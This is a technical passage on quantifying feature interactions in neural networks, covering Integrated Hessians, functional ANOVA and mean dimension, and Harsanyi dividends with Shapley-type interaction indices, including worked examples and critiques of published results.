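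In their 2020 preprint, Janizek and colleagues compare five methods: Integrated Hessians, the input Hessian, NID, Contextual Decomposition (which tracks a group's contribution through the layers) and a sampled version of the Shapley Interaction Index, which averages mixed differences over backgrounds. They write in the main text that Integrated Hessians "outperforms all existing methods on all interaction types", but they exclude the sampled Shapley index from this claim in the figure caption and describe the two methods as equally good in the appendix. In the 2021 journal version, they corrected the text to say that Integrated Hessians beat all the heuristic methods and matched two Shapley-based indices.

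The test doesn't fully isolate interactions. A term such as tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ) or max(xᵢ, xⱼ) contains main effects, and the noise destroys those too, so a method can score well by finding large terms rather than large interactions. NID is at a disadvantage because it ranks pairs once for the whole dataset, while the other methods can select a different pair for each sample.

A second experiment in the preprint used five features and measured the rank correlation between the scores and the planted terms.

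| Method | Products, whole dataset | Products, single inputs | Min/max, whole dataset | Min/max, single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Input Hessian | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| NID | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |

The input Hessian ranks the pairs perfectly over the whole dataset, but it can't show how much a pair contributes to a single prediction. For the term 10x₁x₂, its entry is 10 at every input, while the term's contribution varies in size and sign. Even the best methods do poorly on single inputs when the interaction is a minimum or maximum. This may be partly because these terms also contain main effects, which an interaction score should exclude. On this evidence, Integrated Hessians is reliable for ranking pairs across a dataset, but less reliable for measuring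 how much a pair mattered to one prediction.

The better argument for Integrated Hessians is its speed when there are many features. Janizek and colleagues timed how long different methods took to score all pairs for 1,000 samples on a five-layer network with 5, 50 and 500 inputs. Integrated Hessians was slower than the existing methods with few features, but its running time grew more slowly because a GPU can compute the Hessian in parallel. The sampled Shapley index, with 200 samples, couldn't finish the 500-feature case, which Janizek and colleagues estimated would have taken 1,000 hours. The input Hessian also scaled well. These timings only compare methods that score every pair, so they don't show how fast Integrated Hessians is relative to methods that search for a few strong interactions.

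### Reading the results on real models

Words are discrete, so to apply Integrated Hessians to text, Janizek and colleagues took derivatives with respect to the numbers in each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model. They then summed the results to get one score for each pair of words. DistilBERT's activation function is already smooth, so they didn't need to replace it with SoftPlus.

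In their comparison on "this movie was not bad", the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, but these may be too small to matter. The colour scale of the published heat maps runs to ±0.4 for DistilBERT and only ±0.0015 for the convolutional network. If that scale covers all the entries, the absolute values of the convolutional network's 20 off-diagonal cells add up to at most 0.03. Unless the two models' outputs are on very different scales, it is more accurate to say that DistilBERT has an interaction here and the convolutional network has almost none. This also fits the explanation that only DistilBERT learned negation.

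Saturation can also produce interactions. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the negative adjectives interact positively with each other in DistilBERT. The model classifies "a bad movie" as negative with 99.81% confidence, and adding three more adjectives raises this only to 99.84%. Each additional adjective can change the output less, so their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This is a real interaction in the output, but it doesn't mean that "terrible" alters the meaning of "bad".

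Janizek and colleagues used outside data to check an interaction found in a model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. Integrated Gradients ranked the drug Venetoclax as the most important of 1,235 features, but the drug's effect varied between samples. Integrated Hessians attributed part of this variation to a negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, and the outside data supported this (p = 0.0002). This is good evidence for that interaction, but not for the other pairwise interactions in the model.

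### Growing pairs into larger sets

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has over a billion pairs of pixels, and few of them would be meaningful to a reader. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) therefore use the Hessian to group pixels into sets. They start from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region outlined by Segment Anything, an image segmentation model. They compute that pixel's row of the Hessian and add every pixel whose entry exceeds a threshold, then repeat from the strongest of the new pixels until the set reaches its limit, which is 2,000 pixels for ImageNet photographs and 3,000 for pictures of birds. They build five sets per image. They found SoftPlus too noisy for this method and used a different smooth approximation to ReLU.

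H-Sets justifies this procedure by the rule that every subset of an interacting group also interacts. The reverse isn't true, as shown by the sum of three products on which NID failed. H-Sets therefore finds clusters of linked pixels, and a cluster's size isn't the order of an interaction. H-Sets also applies its threshold to the signed entry, so it ignores negative interactions.

Because of saturation, Mehrotra and colleagues score the sets with gradients instead of the Hessian. They integrate the gradient in the direction of a set's pixels, take absolute values and add up the results for random subsets. They present this as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, the part of a group's effect that no smaller subset accounts for. However, the dividend adds the terms for some subsets and subtracts others, while their formula only adds. Their score therefore measures how much a group matters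 in total, and it would be positive even for x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction.

The evaluation also measures importance. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels with estimates from their surroundings and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. H-Sets did best on all eight combinations of model and dataset, with scores of 0.26 to 0.65 and margins of 0.01 to 0.05. It took 16–46 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with at most 0.25 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

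It is doubtful that the Hessian produced this advantage. As the Hessian threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.8 on one model, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend. Starting from random pixels instead of those chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered the score in all eight cases and left it below the best competing method's each time. Filling the sets with pixels close to the same starting points, without using second derivatives, would show how much the Hessian contributes.

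## Splitting a network's output by interaction order with functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA splits a network's function into a constant, main effects and interactions of every order, and divides the variance of the output among them. This measures how much of the variation each interaction accounts for. Ranking pairs of features by weights or second derivatives doesn't measure this, and the top-ranked pair may account for almost none of the variation.

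### From conditional means to shares of variance

The standard version assumes that the features vary independently of each other. The constant term f_∅ is the mean output. The main effect of x₁ is the mean output at a given value of x₁, minus that constant. In general, the term for a group of features S is

f_S(x_S) = E[f | x_S] − Σ f_T(x_T), over all smaller groups T inside S, including the empty one.

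Written out in full, this is the alternating sum from the first section, with conditional means in place of masked outputs.

Each term averages to zero over any one of its own features. For example, when we average f₁₂ over x₂, E[f | x₁, x₂] becomes E[f | x₁], which equals f_∅ + f₁, and f₂ becomes zero, so everything cancels. This makes the terms for any two different groups of features uncorrelated. At least one feature belongs to only one of the groups, and when we average over it with the rest fixed, one term stays constant and the other averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of the variances of the terms, σ² = Σ σ_S².

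Sobol indices express these variances as shares of σ². A feature's total index is the share from every term that includes it, both its main effect and its interactions. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, use these indices to summarise a whole network in one number, the mean dimension:

ν = Σ |S| σ_S² / σ²

This is the average order of the terms, weighted by variance. It is 1 for an additive function and d for a function that is a single interaction among all d features. It also equals the sum of the total indices, because the variance of a term of order k is included in the total index of each of its k features.

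The product f = x₁x₂ shows how much these numbers depend on the data. If both inputs have variance 1 and mean μ, then

x₁x₂ = μ² + μ(x₁ − μ) + μ(x₂ − μ) + (x₁ − μ)(x₂ − μ)

and the last term is the interaction.

| Mean of each input | Variance of the two main effects | Variance of the interaction | Interaction's share | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 | 33% | 1.33 |
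| 3 | 9 + 9 | 1 | 5% | 1.05 |

The function is the same in all three rows, and its mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere. Only the main effects grow. An interaction share therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network, and the same network can look almost additive on one dataset and purely interactive on another.

### Estimating the terms of a trained network

A network with 784 inputs has more than 10²³⁶ terms, but its mean dimension requires only 784 total indices and the variance of the output. Before division by σ², the total index of feature j is

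½ E[(f(x) − f(x′))²]

where x′ is a copy of x with only feature j redrawn. Half the expected squared difference between two independent draws is the variance, and with all other features fixed, only terms that include j can vary.

Hoyt and Owen compare three ways of choosing the points. The naive method draws a new pair of points for every feature and repetition, which takes 2Nd evaluations for d features and N repetitions. The radial method compares each of N starting points with d altered copies, which takes N(d + 1) evaluations. The "winding stairs" method creates each new point by changing one feature of the previous one, and takes about as many evaluations as the radial method. Reusing points can be less efficient, because one extreme output at a starting point affects all d of its comparisons. For a product of many normal variables with mean zero, the radial method is only about 3/d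 as efficient as the naive one. Winding stairs was the best choice for the image classifier they studied.

Total indices don't identify which features interact with each other. For a specific pair, we can repeatedly draw two inputs that share only those two features, average the product of their outputs and subtract f_∅². This gives the variance of f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂. The same calculation for each feature alone gives the variances of f₁ and f₂, and subtracting these leaves the variance of f₁₂. With 784 pixels there are 306,936 pairs, so this method is best kept for pairs shortlisted by a faster detector.

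*Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) computes the terms themselves as functions. It trains a new network so that the network's mixed derivative with respect to all K inputs matches f. The integral of f over a box is then a signed sum of the new network's values at the 2^K corners. With five inputs, that takes 32 evaluations, compared with at least 10,000 for a standard numerical scheme. To get the term for a group S, the method differentiates the new network with respect to the features in S, evaluates the result at the corners for the remaining features, and subtracts the lower-order terms.

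They tested this on the Ishigami function, sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1x₃⁴ sin(x₁), in which x₃ has no main effect. The method attributed 25.6% of the variance to the interaction between x₁ and x₃, compared with a true figure of 24.4%. On a seven-input function that models a piston, the error was 0.039 with main effects only, 0.016 with pairs, 0.003 with triples and 0.0003 with four-way interactions.

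To analyse an existing network, we have to train the new network on its outputs, so the results describe that copy rather than the original. Limmer and colleagues found the method practical for up to about 10 inputs. Training on the piston function took 858 seconds, against 121 seconds for an ordinary network. ReLU units work poorly with this method, probably because their higher derivatives are zero.

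### When the inputs are correlated

With correlated features, conditional means can flip the sign of an interaction, as in the first section, or create an interaction in an additive function. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, give the example f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a standard normal variable and x₂ is x₁ plus independent noise with the same variance. The mean of f given x₁ is 2x₁, twice the correct main effect. The main effect of x₂ is 1.5x₂, and the term for the pair is −x₁ − 0.5x₂. This term only corrects for double counting, because each conditional mean also picks up the effect of the other feature.

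Giles Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA (2007) solves for all the terms together. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that the terms must fit f as closely as possible on the data distribution, and that each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its own features. For f = x₁ + x₂, the centred main effects and an interaction of zero meet both conditions and reproduce f exactly. Hooker's method must therefore return these terms when the decomposition is unique, so Iwasawa and Matsumori's claim that it can fail on this function too can't be right in that case.

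The product x₁x₂ does change. For standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5, Hooker's conditions give

x₁x₂ = 0.5 + 0.4(x₁² − 1) + 0.4(x₂² − 1) + f₁₂

and the interaction explains 36% of the variance instead of all of it. When x₁ and x₂ tend to move together, x₁² alone predicts much of their product, so that part counts as a main effect. The variances also stop adding up. The main effects have variances of 0.32 each and the interaction 0.45, while the total is 1.25. The missing 0.16 comes from the correlation between the two main effects.

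The decomposition is unique only under certain conditions on the inputs. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, require two things:

- No group of features may completely determine another, unless one group contains the other. Data where x₁ always equals x₂ breaks this rule.
- The remaining dependence must not be too strong. Formally, a matrix built from the maximal partial correlations between all groups of features must be positive definite.

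Their terms are oblique projections of f. With independent features, the function spaces containing the terms are at right angles, so we can find each term by projecting f perpendicularly onto its space. With dependent features, the spaces meet at other angles, so each projection has to run parallel to the other spaces. The matrix in the second condition has 2^d rows, so the condition is hard to check directly for more than a few features.

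Ferrere and colleagues need stronger conditions but get an explicit formula. The inputs must be continuous and lie in a bounded box, and their joint density must stay above some positive constant, so every combination of values in the box must be possible. They build each term from products of Legendre polynomials, which average to zero over the box, divided by the density of the group's features. When we multiply such a term by a function of only some of the group's features and average over the data, the density cancels and the polynomial of any feature missing from the function averages to zero. Finding the terms then only requires fitting coefficients by least squares. The density condition is unrealistic for photographs, since almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise and never occur.

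Purification applies the same idea to models that contain explicit pairwise terms. Benjamin Lengerich and colleagues proposed it in 2020 because the same function can be divided among such a model's terms in many ways, for example with part of a main effect included in a pairwise term. Purification subtracts the average of a pairwise term over one feature and adds it to the main effect of the other, then repeats this with the features swapped. For x₁x₂ with independent inputs of mean 1, averaging over x₂ gives x₁, which moves to the main effect of x₁ and leaves x₁(x₂ − 1). Averaging this over x₁ gives x₂ − 1, which moves to the main effect of x₂ and leaves (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1). These moves don't change the model's predictions. With correlated features, the second step can undo part of the first, so the procedure repeats until all the averages are zero.

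### Partial dependence and Friedman's H

Partial dependence is a simpler way to deal with correlation. To compute PD₁(x₁), we set x₁ to a chosen value in every row of the data, leave the other features as they are, and average the network's outputs. If the network computes x₁ + x₂, this gives x₁ plus a constant, whatever the correlation between the two features. However, this method runs the network on combinations of values that may never occur in practice.

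Friedman and Popescu's H statistic compares the partial dependence of a pair with those of its members, after centring each of them to mean zero:

H² = Σ (PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂)² / Σ PD₁₂², summed over the rows of the data.

For the product in the table above, H² equals the interaction's share of the variance (1, 1/3 and 1/19) only because that function has no other features. In general, H² is the interaction's share of the pair's joint effect, so it is large whenever the pair's main effects are weak. For example, if f = 10x₃ + 0.001x₁x₂ and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the pair x₁ and x₂ gets the maximum H² of 1 but explains only a hundred-millionth of the variance. It is therefore better to report the numerator too, or to use the unnormalised version of H, which drops the denominator.

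Correlation can make H² meaningless too. Iwasawa and Matsumori consider f = x₁x₂x₃, with x₁ and x₂ correlated as in their earlier example and x₃ independent of both. The mean of x₁x₂ is 1, so PD₃ = x₃. But x₂ has mean zero, so PD₁₃ and PD₁ are zero everywhere. The supposed interaction between x₁ and x₃ is then −x₃, which doesn't involve x₁, and the denominator of H² is zero. Iwasawa and Matsumori fix this by subtracting the averages of PD₁₃ over each feature instead of PD₁ and PD₃. LENS makes the same correction to its tables.

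### Mean dimensions of trained networks

Hoyt and Owen measured the mean dimension of a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 98.5% accuracy. They drew each of the 784 pixels independently from 13 distributions. These included black or white at random, uniform grey, and the values the pixel takes in images of one digit.

| Output | Range over digits and distributions |
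|---|---|
| Before softmax | 1.35–1.92 |
| After softmax | 2.83–36.12, plus two impossible values |

Softmax, the final step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, first exponentiates the scores. This turns sums into products, which can have a high mean dimension. The values 936 and 4,109 are impossible because they exceed the number of pixels. Both are for the probability of the digit 1, which hardly varies under two of the distributions, so the estimate divides by a variance close to zero.

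If the mean dimension is ν, interactions of order k or higher can explain at most (ν − 1)/(k − 1) of the variance. When ν is 1.92, that limit is 0.9% for interactions of order 100 or more and 46% for those of order three or more. Main effects must explain at least 2 − ν of the variance, which is 65% when ν is 1.35 but only 8% when it is 1.92. So most of the variance in these networks' pre-softmax scores comes from low-order terms, but for some scores it could come mainly from pairwise interactions.

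Hoyt and Owen find it reassuring that the results before softmax agree across 13 distributions. However, the pixels are independent in all 13 and the resulting images look like noise, so this agreement doesn't show that the results hold for real digits.

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, estimated the mean dimension from the dataset itself by replacing one feature of an input with its value from another randomly chosen input. When features are correlated, the result is no longer a mean dimension. For x₁ + x₂ with variances of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, it equals 2, although the function has no interaction. They therefore switched from pixels to principal components, which are weighted sums of pixels, uncorrelated with each other across the dataset, and added a layer to the trained network to convert the components back to pixels.

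They applied this to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The output was the negative log-probability of the correct class.

| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 21.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 and 8.06 | 19.2% and 21.2% |
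| ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.2% |

Hahn and colleagues conclude that mean dimension grows with network complexity and then levels off. This holds within the ResNets, but DenseNet-121 has a lower mean dimension than ResNet-18 despite having far more layers. They also report two different results for ResNet-101, so small differences between the deepest networks aren't very informative.

These values aren't comparable with those for MNIST because the unit of input is different. For example, a function that squares one pixel has no interactions between pixels, but it contains products of different components when rewritten in terms of principal components.

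To find out where interactions arise, Hahn and colleagues treated every unit inside a network as an output and averaged the mean dimensions for each layer. In LeNet-5, the three ReLU steps raised the average from 1.00 to 1.24, 0.90 to 1.73 and 0.79 to 2.34. The last step, from the final linear layer to the log-probability, raised it from 0.89 to 2.69, which fits Hoyt and Owen's finding about softmax. In an untrained network with 200 independent inputs, the mean dimension was 1.86 with ReLU and 1.05 with the smoother tanh function, so some of the interactions come from the architecture rather than training.

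The averages below 1 would be impossible with independent inputs. Principal components are uncorrelated but can still depend on each other nonlinearly, which probably distorts the CIFAR-10 figures too. This problem doesn't affect a network that Hahn and colleagues trained to imitate a simulator of nuclear waste disposal, because its 12 inputs were independent. That network's mean dimension was about 2.1.

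Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024), in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, avoid the problem of dependence by setting every input to −1 or 1 at random. For such inputs, the ANOVA terms are Walsh coefficients multiplied by parity functions. The researchers trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly with some training labels deliberately wrong. The mean dimension and the test error both peaked at about the width where the network could just fit all its training data. The mean dimension fell again in wider networks, and stronger regularisation lowered its peak.

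In Hahn and colleagues' ResNets, by contrast, the larger networks mostly had higher mean dimensions. The two studies are compatible, because one varied width and the other depth, and they used different input distributions. Together they show that a network's size alone doesn't determine the order of its interactions. Demyanenko and colleagues suggest using the peak as a warning of overfitting, since measuring it requires no data. They also found that networks with a higher mean dimension were less robust, as flipping fewer random pixels changed their predictions on real digits.

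## Harsanyi dividends and Shapley interaction indices from masked inputs

Functional ANOVA describes a network over a whole distribution of inputs. To account for a single prediction, we can mask parts of that one input and compare the outputs, as with "not", "bad" and "film" in the first section. The basic quantity here is the Harsanyi dividend. John Harsanyi used it in game theory in 1963 to measure what a group of players gains beyond what its smaller subgroups gain. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, apply it to networks, with input features as the players. For a set of features S, the dividend is

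I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), over all subsets T of S.

This is the mixed difference of S with every other feature masked. For the three words, numbered as before, it gives

I(1) = −1, I(2) = −3, I(3) = 0
I(12) = 6, I(13) = 0, I(23) = 0
I(123) = 3 − 2 + 1 + 3 − 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = 1

The seven dividends add up to 3, the output for the full sentence. The output for any masked version is the sum of the dividends for all subsets of the words left visible. When only "not bad" is visible, those dividends are −1, −3 and 6, which add up to the masked output of 2.

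To prove that this always holds, let I(∅) = v(∅), add up the dividends of all groups inside a set C, and count how often each output v(T) appears. It appears once for every group S that contains T and lies inside C, with a plus sign if S has an even number of extra features and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If C has k features that T lacks, there are (k choose j) ways to add j of them, so the total coefficient of v(T) is

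Σ (−1)^j (k choose j) = (1 − 1)^k

This is zero unless k = 0, so everything cancels except v(C).

The proof doesn't use any property of the network. If we filled the table of masked outputs with eight random numbers, their dividends would still add up exactly. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, acknowledge that the dividend might be "just a mathematical transformation", so they test whether the same groups have large dividends across different inputs and networks. A later section covers another empirical question, whether only a few dividends matter.

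### ANDs and ORs

A dividend works like a logical AND, because I(S) counts towards the output only when every feature in S is present. If a network outputs 1 when all of ten words are present and 0 otherwise, it has a single nonzero dividend. If it outputs 1 when at least one of the ten is present and 0 otherwise, it has 1,023 nonzero dividends, one for each nonempty group of words. These are +1 for groups with an odd number of words and −1 for groups with an even number. A simple rule over ten interchangeable words can therefore produce many high-order dividends.

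Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) handle this in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* by adding OR interactions, which are dividends computed with the roles of present and absent swapped. The ten-word OR then needs only one term. But the masked outputs don't determine how to split the output between ANDs and ORs. The usual solution is to choose the split that minimizes the sum of the interactions' absolute values. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran this procedure twice on the same sentence and the same BERT sentiment model, changing only the starting values. The two lists of the 100 strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%. Plain dividends don't have this problem, because the masked outputs fully determine them.

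### Sharing out the higher dividends

With 20 features there are over a million dividends, so most explanations show only single features and pairs. Leaving out the higher-order dividends in the example would make the rest add up to 2 instead of 3. Interaction indices avoid this by giving smaller groups a share of the higher-order dividends.

The main indices for pairs are all averages of the pair's mixed difference over different backgrounds. To compare them, suppose that we keep each of the other features with probability p. The mixed difference of "not" and "bad" is 6 without "film" and 7 with it, so its average is 6 + p. The indices differ in which values of p they use:

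- The Banzhaf interaction index sets p to 1/2, so every background counts equally.
- The Shapley interaction index averages over all values of p from 0 to 1, so every size of background counts equally. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined both this index and the Banzhaf version in 1999.
- The Shapley-Taylor index, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, weights p by 2(1 − p), which favours backgrounds with few features.
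- Faith-Shap, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, weights p by 6p(1 − p), which favours backgrounds that are about half full.

The last two weightings are for a maximum order of two. As a sum over backgrounds T, the Shapley interaction index of a group S among n features is

Σ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! × (mixed difference of S on T)

For the example, both backgrounds get a weight of 1/2, which gives (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 6.33. Dhamdhere and colleagues define it as the average mixed difference over random orderings of the features, with only the features that come before both members of the pair present. "Film" comes before both other words in a third of the orderings, so the average is 6 + 1/3.

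The same averages determine the shares. The dividend of a set of t features contributes to the mixed difference of a pair in that set only when the other t − 2 features are present, which happens with probability p^(t−2).

| Index | Score of "not", "bad" | Share of an order-4 dividend per pair | Share of an order-10 dividend per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend alone | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 6.33 | 0.167 | 0.022 |
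| Shapley interaction | 6.5 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Faith-Shap | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.055 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 |

Three of the indices have the same value, 6.5, only because the sentence is so short. With ten features, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair about 28 times as much of the highest-order dividend as the Banzhaf index.

### What each index keeps and gives up

The scores for single words differ more. The table also includes Faith-Banzhaf, a variant of Faith-Shap that Tsai and colleagues describe. Its pairwise scores equal those of the Banzhaf index when the maximum order is two.

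| Index | not | bad | film | not, bad | Each other pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 10.25 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | −3 | 0 | 6.33 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1.17 | −3.17 | −0.17 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1.25 | −3.25 | −0.25 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 2.875, with a constant of 0.125 |

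All five satisfy three basic axioms. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each function. Symmetry means that features with identical effects get identical scores. The dummy axiom means that a feature that never affects the output has no interactions. For single features, the Shapley value is the only score that satisfies these three axioms and efficiency. For pairs, many indices satisfy all four, so each proposal adds a further requirement, and some drop efficiency.

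Efficiency means that the scores of all groups up to the maximum order add up to the output with every word present minus the output with none. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap satisfy this property. The Shapley interaction index does not, because its single-word scores are ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the full difference of 3 before we count any pairs.

It keeps the recursive axiom, which defines a pair's score as the change in one feature's score when the other goes from always absent to always present. The Shapley value of "not" is −1 when "bad" is always absent and 5.5 when it is always present, so the pair's score is 6.5. The Banzhaf index also satisfies this axiom, with Banzhaf values in place of Shapley values.

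The Banzhaf index also satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if we merge two features into one unit, the unit's score is the sum of their scores. Treating "not bad" as a single unit gives a Banzhaf value of 2.5, which is 2.25 + 0.25. The Shapley value of the unit is also 2.5, but the separate Shapley values of "not" and "bad" add up to 2.67. 2-efficiency is useful when the choice of units is somewhat arbitrary, as when a language model splits a word into several tokens.

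The Shapley-Taylor index adds the interaction distribution axiom, under which higher-order dividends go only to groups of the maximum order. Smaller groups keep only their own dividends, which is why "not", "bad" and "film" score −1, −3 and 0. Tsai and colleagues object that these scores don't reflect a word's effect when other words are present.

Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf drop the recursive and distribution axioms and instead use as scores the coefficients of the order-two formula that predicts the masked outputs with the smallest weighted squared error. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally. Faith-Shap weights them by size and requires the formula to match the outputs on the empty and full inputs exactly, which gives it efficiency. Over the eight masks of the example, the squared errors add up to 0.125 for Faith-Banzhaf, 0.167 for Faith-Shap, 0.333 for Shapley-Taylor and 1 if we simply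 drop the highest-order dividend. However, the better fit means that a single-word score no longer measures the effect of that word alone. For example, Faith-Shap gives "film" a score of −0.17, though the word has no effect by itself.

These differences disappear if the maximum order equals the number of features. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap then both return the dividends.

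### Choosing an index

Harsanyi dividends are the obvious choice for a complete account of one output, if there are few enough of them to read. Shapley-Taylor is the closest shorter version, because its lower-order scores are still dividends and all its scores still add up to the correct total. Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf is best for predicting the network's output under other masks using only pairs. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices measure how two features interact on average across contexts, and their scores aren't shares of the output.

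Some criticism of the Shapley interaction index treats its scores as a division of the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + cx₁x₂x₃, with inputs of 0 or 1. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3, so the pairs add up to c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, or 1.5c in total. If we calculate main effects by subtracting half of each pair's score from the Shapley values of its two features, each feature gets 1 − c/6 instead of 1. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which doesn't follow from its formula.) When c is above 6, a positive main effect would look negative.

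Dhamdhere and colleagues' second example is a vote among three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair, which they find unexpected. Two features complement each other when the third is absent (a mixed difference of +1) and duplicate each other when it is present (−1), and these correctly average to zero. A score of zero from this index therefore doesn't show that two features don't interact, and it helps to report the spread of the mixed difference over backgrounds as well as its mean.

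Tsai and colleagues give an example in which Shapley-Taylor does badly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, and every pair loses 0.1 through friction. The mixed difference for two people is therefore −0.1 on most backgrounds. But it is 1.9 when nobody else is there, because the task becomes possible only when both join, and −1.1 when exactly one other person is there. The pair's score depends on how heavily an index weights these two cases. In Shapley-Taylor, the empty background has a weight of 18% and the pair scores 0.1. The weight and score are 10% and 0 in the Shapley interaction index, 4.5% and −0.091 in Faith-Shap, and 0.2% and −0.113 in the Banzhaf index.

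Tsai and colleagues consider a score near −0.1 sensible. The dividend would be 1.9, which is correct as a measure of what two people achieve together when nobody else helps. Indices that rely on nearly empty backgrounds also require care with text and images, because an input with almost everything masked is usually far from anything in the network's training data. The network's output on such an input may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary inputs.

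### How noise grows with order

A dividend of order m adds and subtracts 2^m masked outputs. If each output contains independent noise with variance s², the variances add regardless of the signs, so the noise in the dividend has variance 2^m s². Its standard deviation doubles with every two features added. A standard deviation of 0.01 in each output becomes 0.02 at order two, 0.06 at order five and 0.32 at order ten.

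A trained network usually returns the same output for the same input, but rounding and the random choice of replacement values for masked features can still add noise. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, outputs between 4 and 8 are multiples of 1/32. Rounding to the nearest multiple produces an error with a standard deviation of about 0.009, so a noise level of 0.01 is realistic.

High orders also contain many groups, which gives noise many chances to produce a large dividend. Li and Zhang count a dividend as salient if it exceeds 5% of the strongest one. Suppose the strongest is 6, so the cutoff is 0.3, and the outputs have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 20 features, there are 184,756 groups of order ten, and about 35% of them would pass the cutoff even if none had a real interaction. With only ten features, noise would push about six of the 1,024 dividends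 over the cutoff, nearly all of order seven or more.

Experiments with noisy inputs show a similar pattern. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports that when small Gaussian perturbations were added to the input, the variance of the dividends grew roughly exponentially with the order. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), high-order interactions were less stable even though the ratio of noise to signal in a group's own features was about the same at every order. This suggests that the pattern isn't explained just by larger groups containing more perturbed features. The formula 2^m s² doesn't apply exactly in these experiments, because the same perturbation affects many masked outputs and their errors can partly cancel.

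Zhou and colleagues faced this problem with KataGo, a program that plays Go better than top human players. Most of the strong interactions between stones that they extracted were of high order. They attribute this mainly to the network's scores levelling off when one colour has many more stones than the other. To absorb noise, they also allowed each masked output to shift slightly and chose the shifts that made the interactions sparsest, but this can also remove small real interactions.

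A more direct check is to estimate s by repeating the measurement with different replacement values or higher numerical precision, and compare each dividend with 2^(m/2) s. If s is 0.01, a dividend of 0.5 would be only 1.6 standard deviations from zero at order ten, but 25 for a pair. Without such an estimate, a reported interaction among ten features is weak evidence that the network combines all ten.

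Low-order indices are much less sensitive to noise because they average over many backgrounds. With ten features and noise of 0.01 in every output, the noise in a pair's score is 0.02 for the dividend, 0.003 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.001 for the Banzhaf index.

### The cost of exact values

Computing every dividend of an input with n features requires all 2^n masked outputs. That means 1,024 calls for 10 features, 1,048,576 for 20 and 1,073,741,824 for 30. At 1,000 calls per second, each input would take about one second, 17 minutes or 12 days, respectively. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated every subset only for inputs with up to 25 features, which means up to 33.6 million subsets per input.

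The arithmetic afterwards takes little compute by comparison. We go through the features one at a time and, for every set containing that feature, subtract from its value the current value for the same set without the feature. After the last feature, the table holds the dividends. For 20 features, this takes about 10 million subtractions.

Low-order dividends don't need the full table. For 30 features, the dividends of all single features and pairs take only 466 model calls. But unless we know in advance that the higher-order dividends are zero, the exact Shapley interaction index of even one pair takes all 1.07 billion calls, because every background counts towards it. For larger inputs, researchers therefore estimate the indices from a sample of masks, using methods that a later section covers.

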